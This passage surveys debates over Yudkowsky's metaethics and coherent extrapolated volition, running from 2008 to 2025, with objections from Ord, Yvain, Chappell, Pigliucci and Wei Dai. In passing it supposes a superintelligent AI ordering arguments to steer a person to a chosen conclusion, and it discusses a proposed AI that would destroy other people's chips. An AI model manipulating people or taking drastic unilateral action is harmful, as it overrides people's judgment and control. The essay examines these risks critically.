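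Ord tested these definitions with a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would persuade her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no further argument would change her values. Ord's summary implies that Q_Mary is "What maximizes the sum of pleasure?" rather than "What maximizes Mary's pleasure?"

Yudkowsky answered that Q_Mary contains the first question together with Mary's responsiveness to the arguments. EV_Q_Mary may well be the second question, and he thought the ordinary word "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary. So in Mary's case he reached the same result as the summary he had rejected. The two accounts differ over which changes to Mary count. Yudkowsky's excludes changes that arguments didn't produce, such as a drug making her care about everyone.

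Ord also asked whether it matters if Mary is strongly opposed to changing her values. Yudkowsky admitted that some religious fundamentalists might value never changing. He said that responding to factual arguments is always valid, but added that this was his own moral judgment. The distinction between learning and tampering therefore depends on someone's morality, and in Mary's case that might be Yudkowsky's rather than her own.

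Ord also asked whether gradual changes that are each good could add up to a bad one. Suppose P's second set of values is good by the standards of the first, and the third is good by the standards of the second but not of the first. Yudkowsky replied "That's progress", noting that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilization. But a society that got worse by small steps, each acceptable to the people who took it, could give the same reply. The example of the Greeks therefore doesn't answer one reader of *The Meaning of Right*, who asked how the theory tells moral progress from moral corruption.

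Four days later, in the discussion of *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, Ord was still asking for a precise statement. He wanted a short text that linked a moral judgment to ordinary facts, so that other people could apply it and look for counterexamples. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure what Ord wanted, and that he distrusted ideas dressed up as mathematics. Another commenter then tried to state the view for him, suggesting that to judge that someone should do something is to say that it solves a problem defined by mental machinery you share with that person.

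Ord welcomed the attempt and asked what happens when the other person is a murderous psychopath who doesn't share the machinery. We can surely still judge that the psychopath shouldn't kill. He also asked how an act can be the answer to a list of questions when it gives you less fun and other people more. Settling this requires some weighting, which neither Yudkowsky's examples nor the commenter's version includes.

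### The order of the arguments

Yudkowsky said he would happily define morality by what people would think after hearing all the relevant arguments if he could get away with it, but that nobody building an AI can. Deciding which arguments are "relevant" already requires distinguishing good influences from bad ones. People's values are also not very coherent, so a person might settle on different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

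Someone therefore has to choose a procedure, and that choice is open to moral criticism. Defining EV_Q_P as whatever EV_Q_P implies it should be can't avoid this. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a calculation would either never finish or be able to return any answer, the same flaw as the self-referring calculator. The procedure has to start from Q_P as it currently is.

Yudkowsky didn't think the order in which you hear arguments mattered much in everyday life, and he thought anyone who tells you a true fact that bears on your morals is helping you. A superintelligent AI is different because it could search an enormous number of sequences for one that leads you to a chosen conclusion. Ten arguments can be put in 3,628,800 orders. His main idea was to have the AI work through all the possible sequences and see how far the results agree. Suppose nearly every order leaves you wanting children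 to survive, but only half leave you opposed to eating meat. The AI would then protect children and take no side on meat. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same rule to humanity instead of one person.

In the discussion of *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky also said he would probably aim to extrapolate volition across gaps as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world. A petty thief's extrapolated volition would be that of someone who had read everything in the Library of Congress.

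That much extrapolation may leave little agreement. A commenter named Marcello suspected that even one person's values would not settle down, and that the outcome could depend on their mood or whether they had just had a cup of coffee. A philosopher commenting as Richard concluded that there may be no fact about what Bob's morality is if different schedules of information would lead him to different views, each of which he would then hold against all further argument. In that case, an AI that acts only on agreement would be safe but might never do anything.

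Wei, another commenter, thought that agreement could be dangerous too, because human minds did not evolve to hear every possible moral argument. The conclusion that most paths reach might therefore be an accident, and might horrify us now. He asked whether Yudkowsky would let the AI go ahead if most paths led to voluntary human extinction. Running the arguments in every order also doesn't settle what counts as an argument. Someone in the discussion of the August post asked whether hitting a person with an iron rod would count.

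About a decade later, another reader defended the approach without assuming that every path leads to the same answer. The reader imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful person, living comfortably and debating until a large majority backs a plan. Slightly different versions of this procedure would probably choose different futures, but the reader would be happy with one picked at random, because having several acceptable answers doesn't make a universe of paperclips acceptable. This is a fair reply to Marcello if most of the possible futures are good, but Wei's question was whether they would be.

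## 2008 to 2026: objections, replies and restatements

Even if everyone arrived at the same values regardless of the order in which they heard the arguments, critics could still ask why "right" should refer to those values and not to the values of some other kind of mind. Yudkowsky's readers raised this question while he was still publishing the series and were still arguing about his answer in late 2025.

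### The umpire's rulebook

Yudkowsky thought many readers were confusing "do the right thing" with "do the human thing" or "do my own thing". In August 2008 he tried to explain the difference with an analogy from mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and nobody has ever derived a falsehood from it. You can safely build a stronger system by adding the axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. But if the added axiom says that everything the new system itself proves is true, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that the new system can prove anything, even that 2 + 2 = 5.

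Yudkowsky wanted moral reasoning to resemble plain Peano arithmetic. In his view, people should conclude that an act is right because of a particular argument, such as that it saves a child, and never just because they approve of it. Adding the rule "Whatever I prefer is right" would be like adding the axiom that makes arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter called Yvain thought the theory was brilliant but couldn't see how it differed from relativism. In a comment on *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, he imagined an umpire who settles close calls by doing whatever benefits the Yankees. A second umpire always follows Rulebook X, but he wrote it himself, and its instruction is to do whatever benefits the Yankees. His calls are correct by Rulebook X, but he is as biased as the first umpire.

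The comparison is a little unfair, because Rulebook X favours one team by name, while the computation Yudkowsky describes includes fairness to strangers. But Yvain was complaining about how people select the standard. He pointed out that intelligent design theory doesn't mention God either, yet most people call it a Christian theory because only a Christian would choose it. In the same way, only a human would pick Yudkowsky's computation out of all the possible ones.

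Yvain accepted that nobody can justify induction without relying on it, but he kept it because he suspected that the universe really does work that way. By contrast, he would believe that carrots taste bad only because he was Yvain. On this view, priors can be right or wrong about the world, unlike values, which depend only on the people who hold them.

A coin shows what it means for a prior to answer to the world. Suppose one person's opinion is as firm as if they had seen one head and one tail, and another's as if they had seen nine heads and one tail. Statisticians write these priors as Beta(1,1) and Beta(9,1). The two people start by giving heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Then they watch 1,000 tosses, of which 500 land heads, and their probabilities for the next toss become:

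(1 + 500) / (2 + 1,000) = 0.500

(9 + 500) / (10 + 1,000) = 0.504

The gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.004, although neither person had to accept the other's prior.

It is hard to find anything that would do this for values. A human and a paperclip machine could watch the same thousand years of history and come to agree on every prediction, but would still want different things. Moral arguments are the nearest equivalent to the tosses, but they persuade only those whose existing values make them receptive. If humans did converge after hearing enough arguments, it would probably be because their values were similar to begin with.

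But priors don't always converge. Someone who always expects the rarer result might give heads a probability of (t + 1) / (h + t + 2) after seeing h heads and t tails. After 900 heads and 100 tails, this person gives the next head a probability of 0.10, while the person who started with Beta(1,1) gives it 0.90. Their beliefs are coherent, and if they reason the same way about their own record, they will take their many failures as a sign that the method is likely to succeed next time. Commenters on *Probability is Subjectively Objective* also discussed results by the statisticians Diaconis and Freedman, which show that even less unusual priors can fail to converge on the truth in models with infinitely many dimensions.

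Yvain's contrast still holds in a narrower form. The person who expects the rarer result is trying to predict the coin and failing, whether or not they admit it, while a machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips hasn't failed at anything it was trying to do.

### Chappell's reading

In 2011 the philosopher Richard Chappell proposed on LessWrong that Yudkowsky was treating "right" as a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every imagined situation. The name "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid because it refers to the same man even when you imagine that he never invented anything. "The inventor of bifocals" also picks out Franklin, but it would have picked out someone else if someone else had invented them.

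On Chappell's reading, your desires, or some idealized version of them, determine which goods "right" picks out. The word then means "promotes those goods", and your desires aren't part of its meaning. If you imagine having a murderer's desires, murder is still wrong, because you are describing the situation in your present language. The murderous version of you would speak a slightly different language, in which "murder is right" is true. This accounts for Yudkowsky's verdict on the pill without requiring any mysterious moral facts.

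Chappell still rejected the theory, partly because it seems to rule out fundamental moral disagreement. He imagined that Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either one's mind. Most people would say that they disagree about whether abortion is wrong. But if each one's "right" refers to a different standard, they are only talking past each other, like an American and an English fan arguing about whether football players may throw the ball.

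A commenter replied that humans share the evolved machinery behind their moral opinions, so Bob and Jane can argue about what their common standard implies. Chappell answered that this explains only superficial disagreement, such as disagreement about the best means to a shared end. It doesn't explain how two people can still disagree when both know everything that follows from their values.

Another commenter imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in mile-high digits, leaving out the 137th. It would ignore anyone who told it that the omission was arbitrary, because listening wouldn't help it write the numbers. The commenter asked what use it was to call such an agent unreasonable. Chappell replied that "irrational" is a criticism, like "foolish", and doesn't just mean "bad at getting what you want". He thought that an agent with strange values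 could share our concept of a reason and still be wrong about what it had reason to do, but he wasn't predicting that it would change its mind. His reply describes the standard he believes in, but it doesn't give a doubter any reason to accept that the standard exists.

Chappell also thought the theory made people implausibly infallible. If your deepest values determine what "right" means, you can know without investigation that those values are right. Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that people know their own values poorly, so they can be mistaken about almost any moral question. Chappell agreed, but said you could still be certain that your deepest values, whatever they turn out to be, are the right ones. One participant in the discussion, who doubted that objective morality exists, still found this a real problem because they wondered whether even coherent extrapolated volition would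 be on the right track.

The parallel with probability fails here. Yudkowsky could admit that some priors are better than yours because the lottery has a result, and some priors give that result a higher probability. In his account of morality, your present opinions can be worse than the ones you would reach after hearing more arguments. But morality has no equivalent of the lottery result, so it makes no sense to say that your final standard is mistaken.

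Finally, Chappell objected to letting desires determine what moral words refer to, even if those words aren't about desires. A defender replied that nothing more objective is possible, because information about morality can be found only in minds, and different possible minds contain different information. Chappell answered that this is an equally good reason to accept error theory, the view that moral claims purport to describe objective standards but no such standards exist. The defender's reply works only if people who call an act wrong are claiming less than Chappell thinks they are.

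### Morality as logic

Yudkowsky restated his theory in the December 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged*. It begins with a scene by the novelist Terry Pratchett in which Death challenges Susan to grind the universe to powder and show him one atom of justice. Yudkowsky replies that you can put two apples and three apples on a table and compare the product of the two numbers with 6. The product is 6, even though you won't find a 6 by grinding up the table. He argues that people who judge the universe are likewise comparing it with something logical, which isn't one of the objects in it.

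He supported this with a common atheist argument that if a change in God's opinion couldn't make it good to slaughter babies, goodness doesn't come from God. Yudkowsky added that no other change could make it good either, including rewriting a stone tablet of morality. He concluded that what is right must be a logical matter, since we can't coherently imagine a world in which a logical truth is false.

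The conclusion that rightness is a logical object doesn't follow if "right" is a rigid designator. Many philosophers think that "water" rigidly picks out H₂O, so no rearrangement of the world would produce water made of something else, but they don't infer that water is a logical object. The stone tablet example shows that "right" keeps its reference when we imagine other worlds, but not what kind of thing it refers to.

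Yudkowsky also illustrated the theory with mathematical elegance. Mathematicians get a feeling of elegance from a proof that is unexpectedly short or general. If you rewired a mathematician's brain to produce that feeling whenever a proof contained a lot of vowels, the feeling would then be about vowels, and those proofs wouldn't become elegant. Similarly, he thinks a paperclip machine has no rival opinion about which outcome is better, because it calculates only which one contains more paperclips.

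In the same essay he mentioned that several philosophers had compared his view to rigid designation, but he declined the label. He took it to mean that certain words have built-in meanings, and he said he cared about fairness, not the word "fair". Readers familiar with the philosophy of language told him he had misunderstood the term. "George Washington" is rigid as we use it, even though people elsewhere could give that name to another man.

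Chappell explained that he had used the idea only to show how desires could select what moral talk is about without being part of its subject. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded good to him, but he would like to say it without relying on the notion of reference. He preferred to talk about how moral concepts came to have the power to move us. He seems to have rejected the label more than the theory behind it, and Chappell's objections still apply to him.

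In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) agreed with Yudkowsky that three people who find a pie should each get a third, but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that moral judgment is logic "all the way down". He argued that logic has to start from axioms, and that neither logic nor physics gives a reason to prefer conscious life to paperclips. He thought the axioms of morality come from the biology of conscious social animals.

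A commenter replied that Yudkowsky would probably agree, since biology explains why humans care about this particular logical object. Pigliucci answered that in that case morality isn't entirely logic. Yudkowsky can fairly say that the origin of a question isn't part of its answer, just as the history of calculators isn't part of arithmetic. But Pigliucci, like Yvain, was asking why we should answer this question in particular, and logic alone can't settle that.

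Pigliucci was less sympathetic to Wei Dai, who had responded to Yudkowsky with a short post, *Morality Isn't Logical*. Dai argued that mathematicians have proofs and a reliable way to check them, whereas people can cast doubt on almost any moral argument with another one. Pigliucci replied that logic also covers inductive reasoning, and that people dispute the facts about vaccines and climate change too. That is true, but researchers can test claims about vaccines by vaccinating people and seeing who falls ill, and Dai's point was that moral arguments have no agreed test.

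### If a person's values don't agree

Another objection, from a LessWrong commenter in the same period as Chappell's, is that "right" might not name anything if a person's extrapolated values had nothing in common. The commenter thought "right" should still mean something in that case, and that a satisfactory theory would have to do at least as well as telling people to follow their present preferences.

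Yudkowsky had answered part of this in 2008, when several readers warned him that values might diverge. He had never claimed, he said, that extrapolation gives a single outcome, only that the AI should act where the outcomes agree. He conceded that it would be a dilemma if large parts of humanity were already heading towards different final values. His answer covers what an AI should do, but not what "right" means when the outcomes conflict.

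One way to extend the theory is to call an act wrong if it comes out wrong under every extrapolation, right if it comes out right under all of them, and undecided otherwise. "Right" would then apply to nothing only if the extrapolations agreed on nothing, which is hard to believe of an ordinary person. But many of the questions people most want answered might have no answer.

In the discussion with Chappell, someone compared this situation to arithmetic, where no usable list of axioms settles every question about the whole numbers, yet we don't doubt that we are talking about something definite. The reply was that nearly everyone accepts the same axioms for arithmetic, and that these settle much of what we want to know, whereas in ethics people disagree about the starting points too.

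A commenter named Vladimir defended the theory by treating agreement as only a rule of thumb. On this view, a mind should use its present judgment to decide how to reflect, then reflect on that method and correct any step it comes to regret. The original objector answered that Yudkowsky wanted fixed definitions of extrapolation and coherence, so Vladimir was proposing a different theory. Vladimir's proposal is also a weak safeguard against corruption, because a mind that has changed for the worse may not regret the change.

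### Building a theory into an AI

Unresolved objections are normal in philosophy, but they are more worrying if someone intends to build an AI that depends on the disputed view. In November 2025 Dai published a warning about this, *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics*. In it he recalls being an intern in a software company's cryptography department, where he had to review a random number generator invented by someone in another department. He had no experience with that kind of code-breaking, but he quickly found a way to predict the generator's output. Cryptographers learn from episodes like this to distrust their own inventions and use algorithms that have survived years of attacks.

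Philosophers rarely get such a clear refutation. If you show that a theory has a terrible consequence, its defender can accept the consequence. Dai thinks this makes it even easier to be overconfident about philosophy than about codes.

In a footnote, Dai says he wants people not to be so confident in a metaethical theory that they would build something highly consequential that depends on it. He isn't telling them to stop inventing such theories. In the discussion, he gives examples of what could go wrong. If there are moral facts independent of human attitudes, an AI that follows human values may pursue the wrong goals. If there are no such facts, an AI built to discover and obey them could be disastrous. And if the designers assume that people can't be wrong about their values, the AI won't help people notice their moral mistakes.

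Dai has made the same criticism of Yudkowsky, accusing him of having treated metaethics as a solved problem. Dai thinks nobody should put a philosophical theory into an AI while most professional philosophers think the theory is wrong. One reader asked why anyone should defer to academic philosophers if their field rewards the wrong things, but conceded that you can't show you are right just by showing that other people are wrong.

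Several commenters on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* questioned the comparison with cryptography. A programmer who gives up on inventing a code can use a standard one, but no metaethical theory has survived every attack. Dai accepts this and says the analogy is about overconfidence. He suggests that researchers look for AI designs that would turn out acceptably under every metaethical position people seriously hold. If they can't find one, he says, they should tell company leaders and governments so and support a pause in AI development.

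Another commenter denied that disagreement is a good reason for doubt, and said we should ask where the conflicting intuitions came from. The commenter suggested that people may feel some acts are wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes because societies reward strong moral convictions, in which case they would feel this whether or not it was true. The commenter was not fully satisfied with this explanation. Even if it works, it counts against belief in independent moral facts but doesn't show that Yudkowsky's alternative is correct.

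Dai returned to Yudkowsky's plans in December 2025. A reader replying in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued that any project to build superintelligent AI, including a large international one, would rely on its own metaethics. If so, stopping one small team wouldn't remove the problem, although it might allow more people to examine the theory first.

Another participant in that discussion thought that a team with a real solution, checked several times over, should probably go ahead. Dai replied that some widely used algorithms with published security proofs turned out years later to be insecure, because the proofs rested on a false assumption, even though outside researchers had every incentive to find the errors. Dai thought a small team working quickly and in secret would be less likely to catch a mistake, especially in a subject where experts disagree about what counts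 as one. The participant later answered that experts can sometimes know a system is secure against a certain class of attacks, and still doubted that Yudkowsky had been overconfident.

Dai also said he would put less weight on metaethics if he were criticizing Yudkowsky's later plan for an AI that performs one limited task. A standard example is destroying the chips that other people could use to build dangerous AI. Dai still doubted that anyone had found a suitable task, since people could start making new chips the next day. But such an AI would not need a complete account of what "right" means. Its builders would have to decide whether the task was right, and they could debate that with other people before switching it on.
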